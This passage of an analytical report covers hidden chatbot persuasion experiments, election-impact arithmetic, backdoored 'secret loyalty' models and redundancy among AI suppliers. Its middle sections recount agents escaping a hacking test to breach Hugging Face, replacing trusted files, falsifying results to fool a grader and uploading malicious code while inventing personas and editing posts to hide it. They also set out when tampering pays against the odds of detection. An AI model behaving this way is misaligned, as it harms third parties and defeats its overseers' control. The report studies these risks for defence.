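Velez and colleagues studied people using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a chatbot with many of ChatGPT's features, ran it on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After a four-week settling-in period, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups.

For the next eight weeks, 1,422 people used a version that followed hidden instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (regular payments to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. Another 1,106 used the ordinary version. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary version, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

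| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |
| 95% confidence interval for the vote | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |

A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. Measured in standard deviations, the hidden effect was only just distinguishable from zero, and the one-point shift in the hypothetical vote could not be distinguished from zero.

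The chatbot rarely had occasion to mention basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and after five weeks only a third of its users had seen a mention. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. Even so, 40% of those users never encountered the subject.

Rarity explains only part of the result. To estimate the effect on people who did receive a message, the researchers divided the average effect by the increase in the share of people reached:

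effect on those reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of an open conversation. The third of users whose earlier chats offered the most openings received 2.4 times as many persuasive messages as the third with the fewest, but were no more persuaded. The messages were also brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open chat. If persuasion depends on the number of claims, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, a passing remark should have little effect.

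The hidden instructions also reduced the model's commercial appeal. Users chatted with the altered version as much as with the ordinary one, but they were slightly more likely to think it was biased or trying to persuade them. They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

### False facts, omissions and questions without a prior view

These results are strong evidence against the idea that a company could quietly shift a whole population's opinions with a few asides. The researchers chose a policy on which few people hold firm views, tested their instructions beforehand and paid people to keep chatting. They expect even smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election. A company could shift opinions more by training a model to persuade than by just instructing it, but stronger arguments would be easier to notice.

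The experiment is a much poorer guide to whether people would believe false facts. Only 99 of the 1,422 people in the hidden-persuasion group began with no view either way, and the chatbot had to bring up the subject. Someone who asks an assistant how often to take methotrexate may have no prior view and has already raised the subject, so a corrupted assistant could give a false dosing schedule as its direct answer.

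An earlier test in the same study came closer to this situation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to present social media either favourably or in a balanced way. The favourable version shifted opinion by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the hidden arguments about basic income. Three weeks later the shift was still 0.101. Hidden bias therefore seems to work better when the subject has already come up, though this test still concerned opinions, not facts.

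If an assistant leaves out a drug's most serious side effect, or a search engine drops the only critical article about a candidate, the user sees nothing suspicious. Velez and colleagues argue that outsiders can detect covert persuasion because it has to appear in what a chatbot says, but this reasoning covers only added arguments, not omissions. Neither Velez and colleagues nor Hackenburg and colleagues tested omissions.

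### From one percentage point to an election

A small effect can still move many votes if a provider has enough users. Suppose *N* people vote, a share *u* of them use the assistant, a share *w* of those users start out against the side it favours, and the assistant wins over a share *e* of that group. Then:

votes moved = *N* × *u* × *w* × *e*

In a two-way vote, each person who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, because one side loses a vote and the other gains one.

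About six million people voted in Florida in 2000, when George W. Bush won the state by 537 votes. In an electorate of that size, if 30% of voters used one assistant and half of those users started out against the favoured side, there would be 900,000 people to persuade. Both shares are invented. The example also assumes that the shifts Velez and colleagues measured for basic income would apply to this vote and last until polling day.

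The effect of open persuasion also depends on how many people discuss the election with the assistant. Velez and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic for US conversations with Claude in late September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. If each user has 80 conversations before the vote, and conversations on a subject are spread evenly among users, the chance that a given user raises the subject at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁸⁰, where *p* is its share of all conversations. This is 34% for elections and 0.8% for voting recommendations.

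| Scenario | People reached | Shift, in points | Votes moved | Change in margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden persuasion, main estimate | 900,000 | 1 | 9,000 | 18,000 (0.3 points) |
| Hidden persuasion, top of the confidence interval | 900,000 | 3.7 | 33,300 | 66,600 (1.1 points) |
| Hidden persuasion, a tenth of the main estimate | 900,000 | 0.1 | 900 | 1,800 (0.03 points) |
| Open argument with people who ask how to vote | 7,200 | 21 | About 1,500 | About 3,000 (0.05 points) |
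| Open argument with everyone who discusses the election | 306,000 | 21 | About 64,000 | About 128,000 (2.1 points) |

Any of these changes would have been enough to reverse the result in Florida, but so would many other small influences in a race that close. At the bottom of the confidence interval, the hidden campaign would make its own side lose 14,400 votes.

Only the last scenario would overturn a two-point lead, or 120,000 votes, and it is the least realistic. It counts a quick question about polling hours as a full debate. People who bring up politics with a chatbot also tend to be more politically engaged and harder to persuade. Participants readily recognised the open chat as an attempt to persuade them, so if a company argued with hundreds of thousands of voters, some would probably post screenshots within hours, as users did with xAI.

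Unlike an ordinary campaign, a provider does not have to guess which contests will be close, because its assistant can reach voters in every district at once.

### Models that secretly favour one side

Grok's altered instructions were plain text that any colleague with access could read, but no such text would exist if someone trained a political loyalty into a model. Bengio and colleagues use "tampering" to mean interference with a model's development that alters its later behaviour. Tampering could give the model a backdoor or a hidden objective that guides what it does. The model might answer normally for years and favour one party only when it summarises news in the last week of a campaign.

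The main worry is that one person or a small group could secretly influence a very capable model and every product that depends on it. This would be misuse by an insider or intruder, but it would look like misalignment to most of the model's developers.

Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but Bengio and colleagues report that nobody has established whether tampering is feasible in practice. Some researchers expect more capable models could carry out more sophisticated secret behaviour, and that people will be able to insert aims that are hard to detect. Others think security measures will be enough to prevent tampering.

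The GPT-4o case is a reason to doubt that ordinary testing would find a secret loyalty. The updated model flattered people openly and often, yet OpenAI missed the problem because none of its tests checked for it. A secret loyalty could be harder to detect, because it might appear only on certain subjects and an insider who planted it might know which tests the company runs.

A model's bias might also appear only with certain users. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes an audit in which 160 ChatGPT users asked the same election questions from their own accounts just before the US midterm elections. They asked with the chatbot's memory switched on and off, because audits usually ignore what a chatbot remembers about the person asking. A model that favoured a party only when talking to undecided voters could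 look neutral to a tester with a new account.

The need for secrecy also limits what such a model could achieve. Rare, brief bias will probably persuade few people, as the basic income experiment suggests, but longer and more frequent arguments would leave more evidence of the bias.

A partisan model could partly avoid this problem by working through political campaigns. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI suppliers could give one side an advantage by choosing which positions their models will argue for, even if both sides have equal access to the models. Suppose two rival campaigns use the same model to write to voters, and it gives one of them slightly weaker arguments. Voters would see only ordinary campaign messages, and the disadvantaged campaign would have trouble noticing unless it could compare its drafts with its rival's.

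## Could an AI system attack these points on its own?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the largest model hub, although nobody had told them to. They were looking for a way to pass a hacking test. An agent is an AI model that uses software tools and takes many steps without a person approving each one.

To corrupt a hub or provider on its own, an AI system needs access to it, the ability to change something that matters, and a goal that the change would serve. The July agents had plenty of access and ability, but they were trying to get a test score and apparently weren't trying to influence what anyone reads.

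### The Hugging Face intrusion

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it without the filters that block hacking in its products, to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. About 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use with its safeguards on. OpenAI meant to keep all the agents off the internet, but it let them fetch software from an internal store, and they reached the internet through that store.

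OpenAI gives this sequence in its technical report on the incident:

| Date in July | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the public internet |
| 10 | An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face logins that had been exposed online |
| 11 | Agents obtain internal passwords and run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 | They gain administrator-level access in several groups of servers and copy private data |
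| 13 | They change a private code repository; the intrusion ends |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 | An alert at OpenAI reveals agents attacking OpenAI's own systems |
| 20 | OpenAI connects the two cases and informs Hugging Face |
| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

The agents ran code on 41 of the production machines that process datasets and took full control of at least one underlying server. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained passwords for Hugging Face's cloud accounts, private network and staff messaging. They got from the first machine to administrator-level access in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports roughly 17,600 actions over two and a half days.

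Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that anyone tampered with public models, datasets or apps. The company also checked the software it publishes and found it clean. The first finding is weaker, and it dates from 16 July, four days before Hugging Face learned who the intruders were. OpenAI's later account is consistent with the first finding, since the change to the private repository was a draft that nobody merged into the working code.

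The agents added their own files to the public site, some containing stolen data. They also confirmed that the 14 logins allowed them to change files. An intruder with such a login could replace the owner's models. The damage would depend heavily on whose login it was, because a few files account for most downloads.

The agents came closer to spreading corrupted software inside OpenAI. From 9 July, an agent replaced a trusted file in the software store with its own version, under the original name. The store kept working, and any program that requested the trusted file could have received the altered one and run it. OpenAI found no evidence that any program did.

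### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion through its own monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort security alerts. A pattern among those alerts revealed the agents. The attack had spread over a weekend, and the company has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day.

Hugging Face's staff then tried to analyze the log of 17,000 events with leading AI models hosted by outside companies. They had to send these models large amounts of real attack code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. So the staff ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on Hugging Face's own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen passwords stayed in-house.

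More than one provider's safeguards blocked the defenders' requests, so switching to another hosted model might not have helped. Rival services with similar rules can all refuse a defender at the same time, which is a kind of common-cause failure. Hugging Face advises defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack, but does not conclude that providers should drop their safeguards.

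OpenAI had several earlier warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes in the software store, and an internal team saw some of this activity and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to agents taking the ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that it could continue. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the store, and the next day investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI therefore rebuilt the store and resumed hacking tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet within about a day.

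The incident managers had not realised how much the agents were communicating. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. The alert two days later concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files, including two that Hugging Face had already replaced. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone after 13 July, the company might have taken much longer to learn that its own models were responsible.

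### What the agents were after

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

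Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks. No model has ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, according to OpenAI, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore far more likely to come up there than one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47 times

The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they had read the research paper behind the test, and they believed a grader would check their transcripts and disqualify any agent that cheated. OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have gotten perfect scores by submitting the answers they already had.

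Instead, the agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly for clues about how the grader worked. The researchers used software to classify why 100 agents joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as interested in the grader and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. The grader was the main motive for about 60%, and solutions or transcripts were for about 30%. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for solutions in its own account.

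An agent trying to get an answer can stop once it has copied it, but one trying to fool a grader has a reason to falsify records. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified results, which the researchers describe as small, obvious tests. When the agents reasoned about falsifying results, they thought about the automated grader and seldom about how to deceive people.

They often recognised that they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A few held back, including one that refused to join and another that vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data. Between three and six considered alerting a human or reporting the activity outside the board, but none did.

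Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excludes most of the missed warnings. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. A reader commenting on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* argues that a review on these terms cannot count as independent. The researchers took no payment and say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Their findings are unflattering to OpenAI, which is some reason to believe them.

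A more serious weakness is that Wijk and colleagues relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. The same model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them. They found that it made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

### Misaligned models or poor isolation?

The agents used means that OpenAI did not intend, so the case counts as misalignment. OpenAI found that it had partly trained this behaviour into them. In one training task, a model had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original, and the training software rewarded it for a perfect match. Attempts to probe off-limits systems also became more common during one of the research model's training runs. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier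 calls such conduct "genie behavior", after the genies in stories who grant a wish exactly as worded, whatever damage that does.

Many security engineers see this as a more familiar kind of failure. Elastic, which sells attack-detection software, writes that "the path was familiar" and that its existing rules check for each stage. OpenAI had given many agents the same login for its software store, and the store could connect to the internet. The attack on Hugging Face would probably not have happened if staff had stopped the test on 27 June.

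This reply is right about what should have contained these agents. But it is less reassuring about future agents, because these also found flaws in the store that its maker did not know about. Hugging Face also had no say in how OpenAI isolated its tests, and a hub has to withstand agents run by anyone, including people who mean harm.

Better behaviour would help too. In OpenAI's early experiments, research agents were over 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym when they ran with the company's usual product software and instructions. But companies run very large numbers of agents. If 20% of runs went out of bounds in a test and the product version cut this to 0.2%, a company would still expect about 20 cases in 10,000 runs. The 20% is invented, and most everyday tasks should give an agent much less reason to go out of bounds than an impossible hacking test does.

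### Malicious code in shared software

Two other cases are closer to an attack on the information supply chain, because agents tried to put harmful code where other people would download it.

In the first case, Claude Mythos 5 succeeded. Anthropic was testing the model on a hacking exercise and had told it that it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake left it connected. The model uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model then used login details leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.

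Anthropic (2026) first attributed this mainly to operational failures, because the model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. It later reran the model from points in the transcript with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated copy of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer Claude models did so roughly 30% of the time. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% may not apply to real systems.

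The second case came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise between seven models, with internet access deliberately on and the developers' hacking filters off. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
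|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The institute's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and shut down every run within an hour of the alert, three days after the behaviour began. It found no resulting harm.

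The percentages are rough. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Some instructions also wrongly implied that the exercise had no permitted solution. That cannot fully explain why agents went out of bounds, since agents in some other runs had what they needed to solve the exercise properly and still did so.

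Anthropic and the institute published separate follow-up studies in October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the nine Mythos 5 transcripts, and AISI (2026) treats the case as a failure of both alignment and security. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that in simulated versions of the exercise, the model often attacked even where, if asked directly, it answered that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models produced similar results. A developer therefore cannot reliably predict whether a model will do something by asking it whether the act is harmful.

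### How far AI hacking has advanced

The UK institute also measured the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's results kept improving with more computing power. But the simulated networks had no active defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there did not show that the model could attack a well-defended organisation.

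The Hugging Face case is better evidence on that point, though it involved different models. OpenAI's agents found previously unknown flaws and got deep into the live systems of a company that was watching for intruders. They had unusual advantages, including very large computing budgets and hundreds of other agents to work with. Wijk and colleagues think that a single agent of similar skill probably could not have reached some of the same milestones, even if it ran for a very long time.

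The agents were also noisy: they crashed OpenAI's software store, quarrelled over shared tools and left thousands of traces at Hugging Face. Corrupting a hub quietly takes different skills. The intruder has to choose an important file, change it so that it still passes its users' tests, and leave little trace. None of the 2026 incidents shows an agent doing all of that.

### Would a system with longer aims corrupt a hub?

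The agents' motives were narrow in every case:

| Case | How the agents got access | What they achieved | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Broke out of a test | Administrator-level access and private data | Clues about a grader, and test answers |
| OpenAI's software store | OpenAI gave them use of it | Replaced a trusted file | To pass the test |
| PyPI | Internet left on by mistake | Malicious package on 15 systems | To solve an exercise |
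| UK institute | Internet left on deliberately | Malicious code, refused by a maintainer | To solve an exercise |

The worry about misaligned AI is that a later system will have larger aims and the same access. The argument has four premises:

1. Some AI system will have an aim that lasts beyond its current task.
2. Altering data, code or monitoring at a hub or provider would serve that aim.
3. The system would expect to gain more from tampering than it would lose if someone caught it.
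4. It would have the access and ability to do it.

The first premise has the least direct support. Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task in its own incidents, even after scanning roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and confirmed no cases of sabotage. But those were earlier models, and AISI points out that establishing what a model will do is much harder than establishing what it can do.

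The message board also suggests that agents can pursue an aim over a long period without any one of them running the whole time. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a second agent with the same task and a much bigger budget, and the second agent then coordinated work by hundreds of others. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the rest. They were only trying to beat a test, but the project continued after many of them had stopped running.

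The second premise is stronger, because the agents tampered with code and records just to raise a score. A system with a longer-term goal could have more reasons to tamper. It might alter training data on a hub to influence later models, alter a provider's code to keep its access, and alter the monitoring to hide both changes. If it ran on that provider's machines, it would also have a reason to keep them running, so corruption would be more useful to it than an outage.

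Controlling what the public reads is useful for fewer aims. An agent would normally have no reason to change the methotrexate page on GOV.UK. But if a developer graded the agent's medical answers against that page, and the agent could edit it, changing "weekly" to "daily" would get a wrong answer marked as correct. An agent with a narrow aim can therefore have a reason to corrupt public information if its work is graded against that information.

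The third premise depends on what the system has to lose. If it gains *B* by tampering unnoticed, loses *L* if caught, and has a chance *q* of escaping notice, tampering pays on average when:

*qB* − (1 − *q*)*L* > 0, which means *q* > *L* / (*B* + *L*)

An agent that expects to fail anyway has almost nothing to lose. If *L* is a twentieth of *B*, a 5% chance of escaping notice is enough to make the attempt worthwhile. This fits the July agents, many of which believed they had already spoiled their scores. One agreed to a risky experiment, writing "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

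A system with long-term goals could lose everything if its developer shut it down. If that loss (*L*) is 20 times the benefit of tampering (*B*), tampering is worthwhile only if the chance of going undetected is more than 95%. Such a system should therefore tamper less often than the July agents did, and mostly where it expects nobody to look. A low number of incidents would then be weak evidence that no such system exists. A system that expects its developer to replace it soon has less to lose by acting now, so it should accept a higher risk of detection.

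As for the fourth premise, agents have now shown that they can get into a hub from outside. An agent that works for a hub or provider may not need to break in, since its employer gives it access to code or data. That access alone does not make successful sabotage likely. In a 2025 assessment of one of its own models, Anthropic found general reasons to be less concerned about most routes to sabotage, but it still needed to examine the main routes individually to reach a conclusion. METR reviewed the assessment and agreed with the estimated level of risk, but doubted some of the evidence. Both the assessment and the review came before the incidents of 2026, which Anthropic's pre-release testing did not predict.

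An AI system's ability to stay hidden remains unproven. The agents that Hugging Face caught were making thousands of attempts at once and seldom tried to avoid human attention. An intruder that wanted to change one popular file could probably do it in far fewer steps, leaving much less for Hugging Face's monitoring to detect.

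## When does a second supplier protect against the failure of the first?

A company can sign up with a second model hub or AI provider in case the first fails. How much protection it gets depends on how often the same event would affect both suppliers, and on whether anyone could tell which was right if they disagreed.

### Failures with a common cause

Suppose two suppliers each fail on 1% of days. If their failures are independent, both fail on the same day with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 days. Now suppose a tenth of each supplier's failures come from something that hits both, such as a fault at a cloud company they both rent from. The shared cause then strikes on 0.1% of days, and each supplier fails by itself on another 0.9%:

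P(both fail) = 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.009² ≈ 0.00108

That is once in 925 days, about 11 times as often. For any failure rate *p* and shared fraction *s*, the formula is:

P(both fail) ≈ *sp* + ((1 − *s*)*p*)²

A third supplier adds very little once there is a common cause that hits all three:

| Share of failures with a common cause | Two suppliers fail together | Three suppliers fail together |
|---|---|---|
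| None | Once in 10,000 days | Once in 1,000,000 days |
| 1% | Once in 5,050 days | Once in 9,900 days |
| 10% | Once in 925 days | Once in 999 days |
| 50% | Once in 199 days | Once in 200 days |

When two suppliers share a tenth of their failures, adding a third reduces joint failures by about 7%, while cutting the shared portion to 1% reduces them by more than 80%. A company with two suppliers should therefore usually look for what they have in common before it pays for a third, and a law that only counted suppliers would leave most of the risk unaddressed.

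The shared fraction is hard to measure because joint failures are rare. In the example, a company would wait an average of two and a half years to see one. It therefore has to look for common causes directly, as GOV.UK's engineers did when they found that their tool for switching away from Fastly partly depended on Fastly.

### How many copies are enough?

During an outage, a working supplier is easy to recognise. With corruption, two copies of the methotrexate page can both load normally while one has "weekly" and the other "daily". The number of copies needed to survive *f* bad ones depends on what the bad ones can do and who has to sort them out:

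| Situation | Copies needed | For one bad copy |
|---|---|---|
| Bad copies can only stop | *f* + 1 | 2 |
| Bad copies can be false, but a trusted hash identifies the sound one | *f* + 1 | 2 |
| Bad copies can be false, and the reader takes a majority | 2*f* + 1 | 3 |
| Bad copies can be false, and the copies must agree among themselves without signatures | 3*f* + 1 | 4 |

A hash takes by far the least effort of any protection against false copies, but it has to reach the reader by a separate route, because someone who controls both the page and the published hash can replace them.

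The last rule comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* by Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982). It applies to groups of machines, such as a distributed database, that must agree on one version before anyone reads it. Suppose a publishing server sends the dose to machines A and B, which then compare what they received. A received "weekly", but B reports "daily". Either B is faulty, or the publishing server sent two different doses. A receives the same messages in both cases, so it cannot determine which machine to ignore.

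A fourth machine, C, solves this. If B is faulty, A has "weekly" from the publishing server and C, and "daily" from B, so it settles on "weekly", as does C. If the publishing server is faulty and sent "daily" only to C, A, B and C each have two reports of "weekly" and one of "daily", so they still settle on the same dose. Digital signatures make the problem easier because B cannot forge a signed message from the publishing server.

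These rules give the number of copies needed to tolerate a given number of bad ones, but not how many will go bad together. GOV.UK's three mirrors could outvote one altered copy. But all three copy the live site every night, so if the live site wrongly gave a dose as "daily", all three would copy the error and the vote would return the wrong dose.

### Programs written separately

Engineers once hoped that if several teams wrote the same program from the same specification, the versions would fail independently. The system would run every version and take the majority result, a method known as N-version programming.

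In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They ran a million random test cases on 27 programs for a simplified missile-defence task, written by students at two universities who had no contact with each other. The programs failed on the same inputs significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A few kinds of mistake, mostly in geometry, caused most of the joint failures.

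Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed a first screening. In a million test cases, two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

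The most common bug was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a much smaller circle may contain them, especially if they lie almost in a line. The bug appeared in programs written by different companies' models and in all three programming languages.

Majority voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three on 131. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, but no group failed on more than 419. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 5,452 failed at least once, which works out to an average of about 416 inputs per failing group. Voting seems to have masked nearly all the unusual bugs, but not the common one, most likely the circle, when two of the three programs had it.

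Results on a wider range of tasks are less encouraging. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) covers 12 models and 224 programming problems. Voting improved results less than half as much as it would have if failures were independent, and no combination of models beat the best single model. Mixing models worked better than running one model repeatedly, while changing the instructions made almost no difference.

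### Do rival AI models make the same mistakes?

Rival models often choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time, against a third if they had picked at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% at random.

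Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from the AI company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A customer who bought both for safety would have had practically the same model twice when it came to errors on these questions.

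Raw agreement is a poor measure of such overlap, because two good models agree mostly by being right. A standard correction compares the agreement observed with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

If two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If the actual figure is 91%, κ is (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) use a refined version of κ that also accounts for which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly. Across 130 models, they found that more capable models made more similar mistakes.

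Similarity between models matters when one checks another's work. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark the written answers of 39 others without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after the researchers accounted for accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51% to 41%. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "monoculture collapse" for when agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. An organisation that has one agent write its health pages and a similar agent check them runs this risk.

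Newer measurements express the overlap as an equivalent number of independent models. If *n* models have errors with an average correlation of *ρ*, the number is:

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

This can't exceed 1/*ρ*, however many models someone adds. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies the idea to ten AI judges that choose the better of two answers, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies it to a panel of nine. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers small models that make rough numerical estimates.

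| Source | Models or estimates | Average correlation | Equivalent independent number | Limit, however many are added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 30 | 0.59 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The tasks differ, so the spread does not mean that one set of models is worse than another. In the panel of nine, all the judges were wrong on the same 51 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

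A majority vote can also reject a correct answer that some of the models gave. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority vote was right on 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so they often outvoted the ones that were right.

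Correlations between pairs can also understate how often a whole group fails. For example, three models would each be wrong half the time if four outcomes were equally likely: all three are wrong, only the first is, only the second is, or only the third is. Any two would both be wrong a quarter of the time, as if they were independent. But all three would also be wrong together a quarter of the time, twice the one-eighth expected if they were independent.

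In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all 67 models tested, from 21 providers, were wrong on the same 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%). An estimate based on pairs of models predicted about 2%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

Chen also asked 79 science questions in two formats. When the models chose from a list of options, at least one of them got each question right. When they had to write their own answers, all of them got the same 10 questions wrong. Lucky guesses may explain some of the difference. People rarely give an assistant a list of options, so multiple-choice tests probably make rival assistants look more independent than they are in ordinary use.

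### Honest mistakes and deliberate corruption

These studies measure unintentional mistakes, many of them on hard questions. Deliberate corruption could be much more or much less correlated across suppliers, depending on where it happens. The answers below are inferences from the incidents and experiments in earlier sections.

| What goes wrong | Would a second company's model help? |
|---|---|
| Someone changes one assistant's system prompt, as at xAI | Yes |
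| One provider's serving software garbles answers | Yes, unless the second product uses the same provider |
| A web index includes a false page | Only if the second assistant uses an index without that page |
| Someone plants false text in Common Crawl | Possibly not, if both developers trained on it |

If an attacker controls only one company, a model from another company is a good check, even if the two models make similar ordinary mistakes. But an attacker who wants to mislead the users of both models can target something the models share. In the first example, a tenth of accidental failures had a common cause, but nearly all successful attacks might have one.

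*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI systems that build and test software, similarly argues that different brand names are weak evidence of independence. Companies train on overlapping public text, sometimes adapt the same base models and test against the same benchmarks. Poisoned text in a common source could affect every model trained on it. Accidental errors can spread in the same way, as the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" probably did.

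### Is one shared algorithm worse than many?

So far, the aim has been to protect one customer. But when everyone makes the choice that is best for them, many can end up relying on the same algorithm, which researchers call monoculture. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that this can leave them all worse off, even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the alternatives.

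A small example with invented numbers shows how. Two firms each want to hire one person, and one candidate is far better than the rest. The firms choose in random order. Each firm can use its own screening tool, which spots her 70% of the time, or a shared tool that spots her 85% of the time. The firms' own tools make independent errors. The table gives a firm's chance of hiring her:

| | Rival uses its own tool | Rival uses the shared tool |
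|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own tool | 45.5% | 40.3% |
| Firm uses the shared tool | 55.3% | 42.5% |

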